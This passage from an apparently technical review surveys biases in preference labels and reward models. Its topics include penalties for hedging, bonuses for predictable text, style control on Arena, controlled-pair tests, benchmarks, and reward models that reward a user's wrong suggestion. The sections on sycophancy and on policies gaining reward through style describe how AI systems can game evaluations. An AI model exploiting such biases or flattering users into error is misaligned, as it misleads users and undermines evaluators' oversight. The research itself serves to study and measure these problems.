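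In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 words, including versions with deliberate flaws. Some had to contain one minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number, while others had flawed grammar or were too short. Crowdworkers, experts and language models then compared the answers. The answers with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical errors. A natural explanation is that raters missed the factual errors, since a wrong date looks just like a right one. But the ratings alone can't rule out that raters noticed the errors and reasonably minded one small factual slip less than a whole answer in broken English.

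### Hedged answers

Small phrases that express confidence or doubt, such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure, maybe", can also affect a labeler's choice. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, call expressions of certainty strengtheners and expressions of doubt weakeners. They counted both in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model.

| Kind of phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
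|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners and strengtheners were both slightly but significantly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of emphatic certainty.

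These counts don't take correctness into account. In another part of the same paper, nine models answered multiple-choice questions and expressed their confidence. Answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with strengtheners. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would reject them more often. To show a bias against hedging itself, an audit would have to compare hedged and plain answers that are equally correct. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of its labels may not reflect people's choices.

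A preference for plain statements can still promote overconfidence. In a trivia game about hard-to-guess capital cities, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. So if training removes hedges from an assistant's answers, users may take the plain statements that remain as confident.

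### Typical wording at equal correctness

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closer to holding correctness fixed. They study typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and that easily processed text seems truer to them. The researchers looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical response got a higher helpfulness rating.

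The study found that, at a given level of usefulness, more typical answers tended to get higher rewards. It modeled the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = α · log π_ref(y | x) + r_true(x, y) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is a base language model, α is the weight on typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

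The consequence for training follows in a few steps from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). Putting the reward above into that exponential gives

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β) · exp(ε/β),

because exp((α/β) · log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The factor exp(ε/β) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. Multiplying by π_ref then gives

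π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

A bonus for typicality therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model is twice as likely to tell one as the other. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the trained policy is four times as likely to tell the more typical joke. An initial ratio of 10 becomes a ratio of 100. When many answers are about equally good, the trained policy concentrates on the few that were already most probable.

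The value 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer has T tokens, a bonus on the average gives a power of 1 + α/(βT). With β at 0.05 and answers of 200 tokens, that is about 1.06, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 12.4. The effect can still be large, because small differences per token add up over a long answer. If the reward has the same scale as the fitted model, and one of two equally good answers is 0.1 nats per token more typical, the bonus multiplies the existing odds in that answer's favour by about 3.

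Matching on correctness ratings makes this better evidence than a raw comparison of chosen and rejected answers. But raters can miss errors, so a fluent wrong response could have the same correctness rating as a correct one. Typical responses may also be clearer or more complete, which would make them more helpful. The finding is compatible with the slightly less human-like tone that Cheng and colleagues measured in chosen answers, because text such as "Boil the egg for seven minutes" can be highly predictable without being chatty.

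### Putting correctness and style into one regression

Once an audit has checked correctness, a designer can estimate how much each property moved the choices. The usual method is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers:

log-odds(A chosen) = b_correct · (correct_A − correct_B) + b_length · (length_A − length_B) + b_tone · (tone_A − tone_B) + …

Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds when one property differs by one unit and the other listed properties are equal. If the more natural answers in the sample also tend to be correct, a regression without the correctness term will attribute choices to natural prose that correctness caused. A regression with the term can separate the two effects, provided the sample has enough pairs in which the correct answer is the less natural one.

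In the invented example, the natural answer wins 80% of the time when both answers are right, so natural prose has a coefficient of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. When a plain right answer meets a natural wrong one and c is 0.40, the right answer leads by 0.08 in log-odds, so correctness has a coefficient of 1.39 + 0.08, or 1.47. If c falls to 0.30, the coefficient on correctness falls to 1.15, below that of natural prose, even though raters care about correctness as much as before and are only noticing fewer errors. A low coefficient therefore shows that correctness had little influence on the labels, but it doesn't show whether raters didn't value correctness or couldn't see it. The reward model will learn the low weight in both cases.

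The regression also assumes that the effects of correctness and style add up, which may not be true. With c at 0.40, a natural, right answer beats a plain, wrong one 88% of the time in the example, but adding the two coefficients predicts about 95%. It is worth tabulating the raw win rates for each combination of correctness and style alongside the coefficients, separately for each kind of prompt.

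Good prediction alone does not show that style distorts the labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models extra information about length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. On the HH-RLHF dataset, this raised their score for distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones to as much as 0.84, from below 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These features, together with the text, therefore help predict people's choices. Without a correctness label, though, nobody can tell how much of this predictive information reflects taste and how much reflects missed errors.

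### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The largest public use of this kind of regression is on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry strength to each. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added four style differences to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' combined total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalized the results to make the coefficients comparable.

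| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

Length mattered by far the most. For two models of equal strength, a lead of one unit in normalized length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficient on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is in the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Adding correctness to the regression could reduce the length coefficient in the same way.

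Controlling for style changed the rankings considerably, although the same model stayed in first place. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena later also controlled for the number of emojis and for tone, which a Gemini model rated on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose.

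Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records further changes to the method. In August 2025, Arena went back to a regression without style terms as the default for ranking models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, layout and loading time.

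More recently, Liu (2026), an independent analyst, studied 98,000 Arena votes. A model using eleven features, including word count, layout and simple scores for hedging and flattery, predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.656. This means it ranks a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time. The flattery score had no significant effect.

Liu then looked at matchups between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. Style predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.585, compared with 0.53 for the models' win rates. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner in close contests, but 0.585 is not far above chance. The coefficient on word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14 in these matchups, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for length came from stronger models writing longer answers. Even when two models are equally strong, one may answer a given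 prompt better, and the better answer may also be better formatted.

None of these regressions includes a measure of whether each answer was correct, so a model's adjusted strength combines correctness with relevance, insight and every other quality the style terms leave out. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better. Subtracting the effect of length would then penalize a model for explaining its reasoning. Style control shows how the ranking changes when the regression treats these features as irrelevant, but doesn't test that assumption.

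### Is style a legitimate preference?

On one view, style is part of what users rightly value. LMSYS calls a strong effect of style unsurprising, since people care about an answer's presentation as well as its content. Headings help readers find a step in long instructions, and a friendly tone may keep a beginner going. If two answers are equally correct, the one people prefer is arguably better, and a designer who removes style from the reward overrides users' preferences.

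The opposing view is that style is a distortion to remove, because people choose quickly and notice pleasant writing more easily than truth. Hosking and colleagues distinguish a pleasing answer from a useful one, and their assertive texts show how much the two can differ. A ranking that rewards style also gives developers a reason to optimize for it. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Such a model is simply a good one if votes are the standard of quality, but anyone who distrusts the votes will want to know what the customization changed.

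Both sides can be right about different choices. The disagreement matters most when style and correctness conflict, and an experiment could help resolve it in those cases. Raters would choose between a plain right answer and a natural-sounding wrong one, then see the verified error and choose again. In the invented example, the right answer wins 52% of the first choices. If the other 48% came from missed errors, nearly everyone should choose the right answer the second time. The figure should stay near 52% if those raters had already seen the error and still preferred the prose. Some people may switch only because the experimenter pointed at the error, so a control group should see an equally prominent note about something harmless.

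When both answers are correct, randomized changes of style provide the useful data. If an editor adds headings to a random half of the answers and changes nothing else, quality can't explain a difference in votes. Such a trial can show that people like headings, but finding out whether headings help them requires another measure. LMSYS has said it wants to run prospective trials of length and layout.

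Zhou and colleagues' trivia game is a small example of such a measure. In some versions, participants played 50 rounds and saw the result of each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. During the first 20 rounds, one group saw five wrong answers worded confidently, and another saw five right answers worded with hedges. The group shown false confidence made good decisions 76% of the time in those rounds, compared with 66% for the group shown needless hedging, so the hedging did more immediate harm. Once the wording matched the AI's accuracy, the hedging group rose to 98% but the false-confidence group only to 86%, never fully recovering. A designer could run a similar game with real prompts and also ask players which wording they prefer, to see whether they like the answers that help them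 decide well.

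## Testing the reward model with pairs that differ in one feature

An audit of the labels shows what a reward model could have learned from its raters, but the model may not have learned a weak pattern in those labels, or may have exaggerated it. The direct way to find out is to compare the model's scores for a controlled pair, meaning two versions of an answer that differ in one surface feature, such as a hedge or a bulleted list, and in as little else as possible.

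### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts like those the assistant will face, with one answer to each, and check that the answer is correct.
2. Make a second version that changes one surface feature and keeps every fact. For example, "Boil the egg for seven minutes" becomes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think you should boil the egg for seven minutes".
3. Score both versions after the same prompt, and record which one scores higher and by how much.
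4. Show the same pairs to people in random order, with several raters per pair, and record the majority's choice.
5. Compare the reward model's choices with the people's choices, separately for each feature and each kind of prompt.

Both versions are equally correct, so correctness can't explain a difference in their scores. The regressions on Arena votes could not rule out that explanation.

These pairs measure how much a feature adds to the score, but they don't show whether it can outweigh an error. To test that, the tester needs another version that contains a mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example scored by URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model.

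| Answer about Schrödinger's cat | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The error costs 0.01 points and the extra clause adds 0.19, so the longer wrong answer beats the short correct one.

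### Why the average gap is not enough

Suppose a tester runs a reward model on 200 controlled pairs. The model scores the altered version higher in 130 pairs (65%), while most raters prefer it in 80 (40%). The reward model therefore favors the feature more often than the raters do, by 25 percentage points. But these percentages don't show how often the model and the raters disagree about the same pair.

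| How the choices overlap | Both pick the altered version | Only the reward model does | Only the raters do | Neither does | Pairs in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 80 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 25% |
| As if unrelated | 52 | 78 | 28 | 42 | 53% |
| As little as possible | 10 | 120 | 70 | 0 | 95% |

If the reward model picks the altered version at rate p and people pick it at rate h, the disagreement rate lies between |p − h| and the smaller of p + h and 2 − p − h. Here the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 25% to 95%, so a tester should report both it and the gap between p and h.

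A reward model can match people's average preference for a feature exactly and still rank every pair differently from them. If people like lists in recipes and dislike them in letters of condolence, a reward model with the opposite preferences could have a gap of zero between its average and theirs.

Some disagreement comes from the raters themselves. A second panel judging the same pairs would show how often two groups of people disagree, which is a fairer standard than zero disagreement. With 200 pairs, the 65% also has a sampling margin of error of about 7 points.

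### When a rewrite changes too much

Testers usually ask a language model to write the altered version, and language models tend to correct other parts of the text as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much this can distort the test. They took movie reviews and added typos only to those that started with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to change whether each review started with a vowel, and scored the rewrites with a reward model whose scores should not depend on the first letter.

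One review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to make it start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A tester comparing these two versions would wrongly conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither contains the typos.

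Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For an original that has the feature, the estimated effect is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

If the original text lacks the feature, the tester adds it and then removes it. As the researchers raised the share of typos, comparing originals with single rewrites gave an increasingly wrong estimate, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

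The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same, on average, whether the model is adding the feature or removing it. It also assumes that these side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. A side effect such as fixing typos plausibly meets both conditions. Rewrites that change length may not, because a model often adds facts when asked for a longer answer and drops them when asked for a shorter one. The two versions then differ in content however many times the model rewrites them.

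In tests on real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewrites than when they compared the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of the simpler comparison. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them only about $60.

Some features can be changed without a language model. For example, a program can delete the bold markers from an answer and leave every word as it was. People can also write the pairs by hand, as Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) did for the 80 test cases in *OffsetBias*. They found that length began to affect a judge model's choices once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, so they kept lengths within that ratio when testing other features.

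### When the model cannot do the task

A reward model that can't tell good answers from bad ones still returns scores, and a tester can easily mistake noise in those scores for a preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini guarded against this in their study of models that judge short stories. Before measuring the models' preferences, they checked whether each model preferred a story to the same words in random order. To pass, a model had to pick the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

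All seven judges passed when asked which story was better. When asked instead which was more creative, the two base models still passed, but the five judges with further training failed. One of those five picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. A reward model that only returns a score has no question to reword, but the same check applies, since it should score the intact text higher than the scrambled words.

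Passing the test shows only that the judge can do that task. Even when asked which story was better, these judges picked a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well they judge relevance.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter for factual questions. To test whether a reward model goes along with a user's wrong answer, it keeps only questions on which the model scores the right answer highest when the user suggests nothing. If the model did not favor the right answer to begin with, deferring to the user might be reasonable. However, a model choosing at random among four options would still pass the filter on about a quarter of the questions, so requiring a correct choice under several wordings would be safer.

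### Five features tested against people's choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made the fullest use of this procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered 100 questions per feature, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it, following the RATE method. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs from Skywork, a Chinese AI company.

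Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The paper calls this miscalibration, although it measures disagreement with raters' choices, not with the intended objective. The results for individual features show why the disagreement rate is worth reporting alongside the gap.

| Feature | Average gap | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About zero | 12.6% |
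| Sycophancy | Small, with the reward models below people | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 27 points (47.5% for the reward models, 20.9% for people) | Over 50% |

The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often and mostly on the same pairs, so the high rate does not by itself show a strong bias. On sycophancy, the average rates were also close, but the reward models and people often favored the agreeable version on different pairs. On jargon, if the reward models and people had chosen independently at their average rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. The reward models did no better than that, so their scores did not help predict which technical answers people would accept.

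When the two versions differed in length, the reward models picked the longer one 60.1% of the time and people picked it 33.7% of the time. Vague answers also did far better with the reward models than with people. The vague rewrites changed more than style, because GPT-4o was told to mention many aspects without giving details on any of them. They therefore contained less useful information, which makes the reward models' preference for them more worrying.

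The human judgments are less reliable than the single figure of 39.4% suggests. The paper scores agreement on a pair as 1 if all three raters agree and 2/3 if only two do, so three people choosing between the two answers at random would average 75%. This baseline is rough because raters could also call a tie. The raters averaged 85.7% on vagueness, where the researchers did the rating themselves, but only 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. A reward model can't agree closely with a majority vote that is close to random, so much of the 40.6% for sycophancy may be noise in the human votes.

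The sycophancy pairs also test for something milder than the name implies. The users' questions expressed opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and the altered answers validated the user without going "over the top". A reward model that scores these answers higher favors agreeable wording, which does not necessarily make an answer less accurate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing a reward model with a language-model judge could therefore make this problem worse.

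### From training data to preference

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models pick up modest imbalances in the data and exaggerate them.

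The evidence for exaggeration is mixed. On jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is slightly below the 54.4% in the training labels. The raters of the controlled pairs differ from both, perhaps because jargon in natural answers often comes with real expertise, while GPT-4o added it to these pairs for no reason. Some of the training labels also don't record people's preferences. The Skywork collection includes the OffsetBias data, for which Park and colleagues had language models write deliberately flawed answers and labeled them as bad.

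An experiment on formatting gives firmer evidence that training data causes such preferences. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the rest chose answers with lists over the same answers without them 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from no preference. The researchers then added pairs in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one only in having a list. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

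So a very small amount of data can create a strong preference, at least when the examples are perfectly consistent and differ in nothing else. Natural data is messier, so the same share would probably have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing models on 200 controlled pairs per format. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. FsfairX, a popular open reward model, chose bold 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%, so testing for one formatting bias does not reliably predict another.

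These researchers treat 50% as the unbiased rate because the two answers have the same content, while Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the reward model's choices with people's. Choosing structured answers 89.5% of the time is a serious bias by the first standard but nearly ideal by the second. A designer has to decide before testing which standard fits the feature, and for some features neither may be right.

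### Hedges, user suggestions and length in newer models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three from Skywork's V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) were at or near the top of public rankings. The fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa, a small text-reading network.

For hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions about math and general knowledge. They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank the possibilities in this order:

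correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

All five models broke the last part of this order by significantly favoring a direct wrong answer over a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average because the models more often preferred the confident wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues, who did not know which texts were correct, found from label counts that raters chose hedged texts less often. This experiment held correctness fixed, and the penalty for hedging remained. It used only one phrase, though, and a shorter hedge such as "probably" might be penalized less.

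The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which confidence level scored best. Ideally, a reward model would favor high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the favored confidence level and the model's own accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

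Another experiment added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model followed the suggestion. It includes only questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so the ideal figures are 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for correct ones.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
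|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

This is sycophancy in the full sense, because agreeing means rewarding an error. The AllenAI model is the clearest case, since it almost always follows a correct suggestion and follows a wrong one more than half the time. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. The model had originally answered all of these questions correctly, yet it got only 60% right when the user supplied the right answer. Many of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so its 63% reflects instability as well as sycophancy.

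To test the effect of length, the researchers paired wrong answers to grade-school math problems with correct answers that were either of ordinary length (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with ordinary answers but often picked the correct answer once it was padded, showing the usual preference for length. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

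Only the padded answers were rewritten, so some of the penalty may come from side effects of the rewriting. If the padding introduced mistakes or confusing steps, a lower score would be fair. Still, the finding suggests that the direction of a bias can't be assumed. The older Skywork models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favored longer answers, while some of their successors penalize them.

Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the median of the others. They correlated this difference with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value for each reward model, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for single language models. Fein and colleagues roughly estimate that this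 kind of style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

These answers were not controlled pairs, so a reward model might favor text typical of one language model because that model writes better answers. Still, the result is a reason to test a reward model when it is paired with a policy from a family it favors, because the policy could earn extra reward for its usual phrasing.

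### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 measure

Building controlled pairs takes work, so many teams start with a public benchmark, of which RM-Bench is the closest to a controlled test. It has 1,327 prompts in four areas (chat, safety, math and code). Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown headings, lists and other formatting. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including most of the wrong ones, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing text from a stronger model. People checked the facts in the chat answers, and unit tests and answer keys determined which code and math answers were correct.

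Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort them into three groups:

- Easy comparisons give the right answer the more elaborate style.
- Normal comparisons give both answers the same style.
- Hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style.

Random guessing scores 50% in each group. In the chat area, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong answers average more than 400, so the hard comparisons there are a severe test.

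The first three rows below come from the original paper, and the last two from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
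| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

Scores have risen a lot since 2024, when the leading model did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5 for its own system, which uses a general-purpose model as the grader.

BTRM-Qwen2 and SOLAR have nearly the same average score, but BTRM-Qwen2 strongly favors elaborate answers and SOLAR somewhat favors plain ones. SOLAR scores 69.4 on the hard comparisons but lower on the easy ones, where the right answer is the elaborate one, so its hard score isn't evidence that it resists style. The easy score minus the hard score is a better measure of style bias than either score alone. It is 56 points for BTRM-Qwen2, −12 for SOLAR and 22 for the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

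An average over subjects can also mislead, for example when a developer is choosing a reward model for a coding assistant. The leading model of 2024 averaged 70.1%, but it scored 95.7% on safety, where refusals look very different from harmful answers, and only 54.5% on code. On the hard comparisons alone, it scored 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code.

RM-Bench also varies only length and formatting. The Skywork model that averages 92.8 accepted a wrong answer 31% of the time in the table of user suggestions (listed there as Skywork-Llama-8B), a weakness the benchmark score doesn't measure.

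The choice of prompts can also change the result. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller reward models, which averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The same models averaged only 32.8% on a set built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. The voters' choice counts as the correct answer in that set, so these models rewarded style even where people had resisted it.

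*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test of competence to replace the original RewardBench. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, math, precise instructions, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). In every category except ties, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. The Skywork model that scores 92.8 on RM-Bench scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2.

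RewardBench 2's main advantage is that its scores correlate strongly with how well reward models perform in use. The original RewardBench had lost this advantage by 2024, when *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse results after training. But RewardBench 2 does not pair each answer with a restyled copy, so when a reward model fails a case, the tester can't tell whether it missed the error or preferred the wrong answer's style. A sensible order is to first use RewardBench 2 to rule out weak reward models, then RM-Bench to check for a preference for length and formatting, and finally new controlled pairs to test any other feature the designer cares about.

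### Do model judges like predictable text?

Typicality, the predictability of a text to a language model, is much harder to test this way. A program can remove a list's formatting without changing its words, but making a story less predictable also changes what it says. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing texts that also differ in content. Most of it also comes from language models acting as judges rather than from reward models.

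*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) reports that GPT-4 favors its own answers. It also reports that model judges rate predictable text higher than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. The paper suggests that a judge favors its own answers because they are familiar to it. People rated the same texts, so the study can show that judges and people differ in this way, but it can't show that predictability is the cause, since predictable texts may share other qualities that judges overvalue.

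*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 short stories by people with 100 by language models. Human readers and a model judge rated the stories without information about who wrote them. On a five-point scale, the readers rated the two sets about equally creative, at 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The judge gave every machine story a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities. Its ratings of the human stories were lower and more varied.

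The judge's scores fell as stories became less predictable to it, on all eleven qualities the researchers measured, even surprise. People's ratings moved in the same direction on most qualities, but only weakly. This is strong evidence that the judge favored machine-written stories more than people did. However, those stories differ from human ones in many ways besides predictability, and the many perfect scores leave little variation to analyze.

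Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether assistant training creates this preference. They took the two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose stories they had measured and used the version from each stage of training as a judge. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers then estimated how the judge's choices changed with the difference in predictability between the two stories, holding length fixed.

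Training caused almost no change in the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which story was better, no trained judge moved toward the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point compared with its own base model. The test used only ten prompts, so the estimate is uncertain, and a shift of up to about 5 points is possible on the pairs that differed most. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges in both families favored longer stories more strongly and were more sensitive to the order of the two stories.

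This near-null result is compatible with the other two studies. It concerns how much the preference for predictable text grew during training, and a judge could have that preference from the start. One family's base model already had it slightly. The models are also small, and much larger ones might behave differently. Each pair also compared stories from two stages of training, so a preference for unpredictable stories would look the same as a preference for stories from later stages.

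Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build cleaner pairs, with both stories from the same model and equal in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story made its writing no less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made the writing less predictable but damaged the stories. One says that a river that hasn't existed for centuries is missing from a map, even though the map shows it. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories produced a smaller difference in predictability and more broken plots. The two researchers, reading without knowing which story was which, preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might therefore be recognizing the better story.

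The style measurements by Fein and colleagues also don't show whether reward models prefer predictable text as such. They subtract how predictable a text is to language models in general, which leaves only a preference for one model's phrasing to detect. A proper test would compare predictable texts with less predictable ones that are equally coherent, perhaps written by people, and would use human ratings of quality to confirm the match.

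## Searching for preferences nobody thought to test

A controlled pair can only test a feature that somebody has thought of, and a longer checklist has the same limit. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in the HH-RLHF dataset for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score. Training on HH-RLHF raised the estimated contribution of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The regression could not have identified a preference for any feature outside those 19.

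The alternative is to start from the scores or the labels and look for features of the text that correlate with them. Several methods do this, and each tends to produce a different kind of false positive.

### Comparing outputs that score high and low

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

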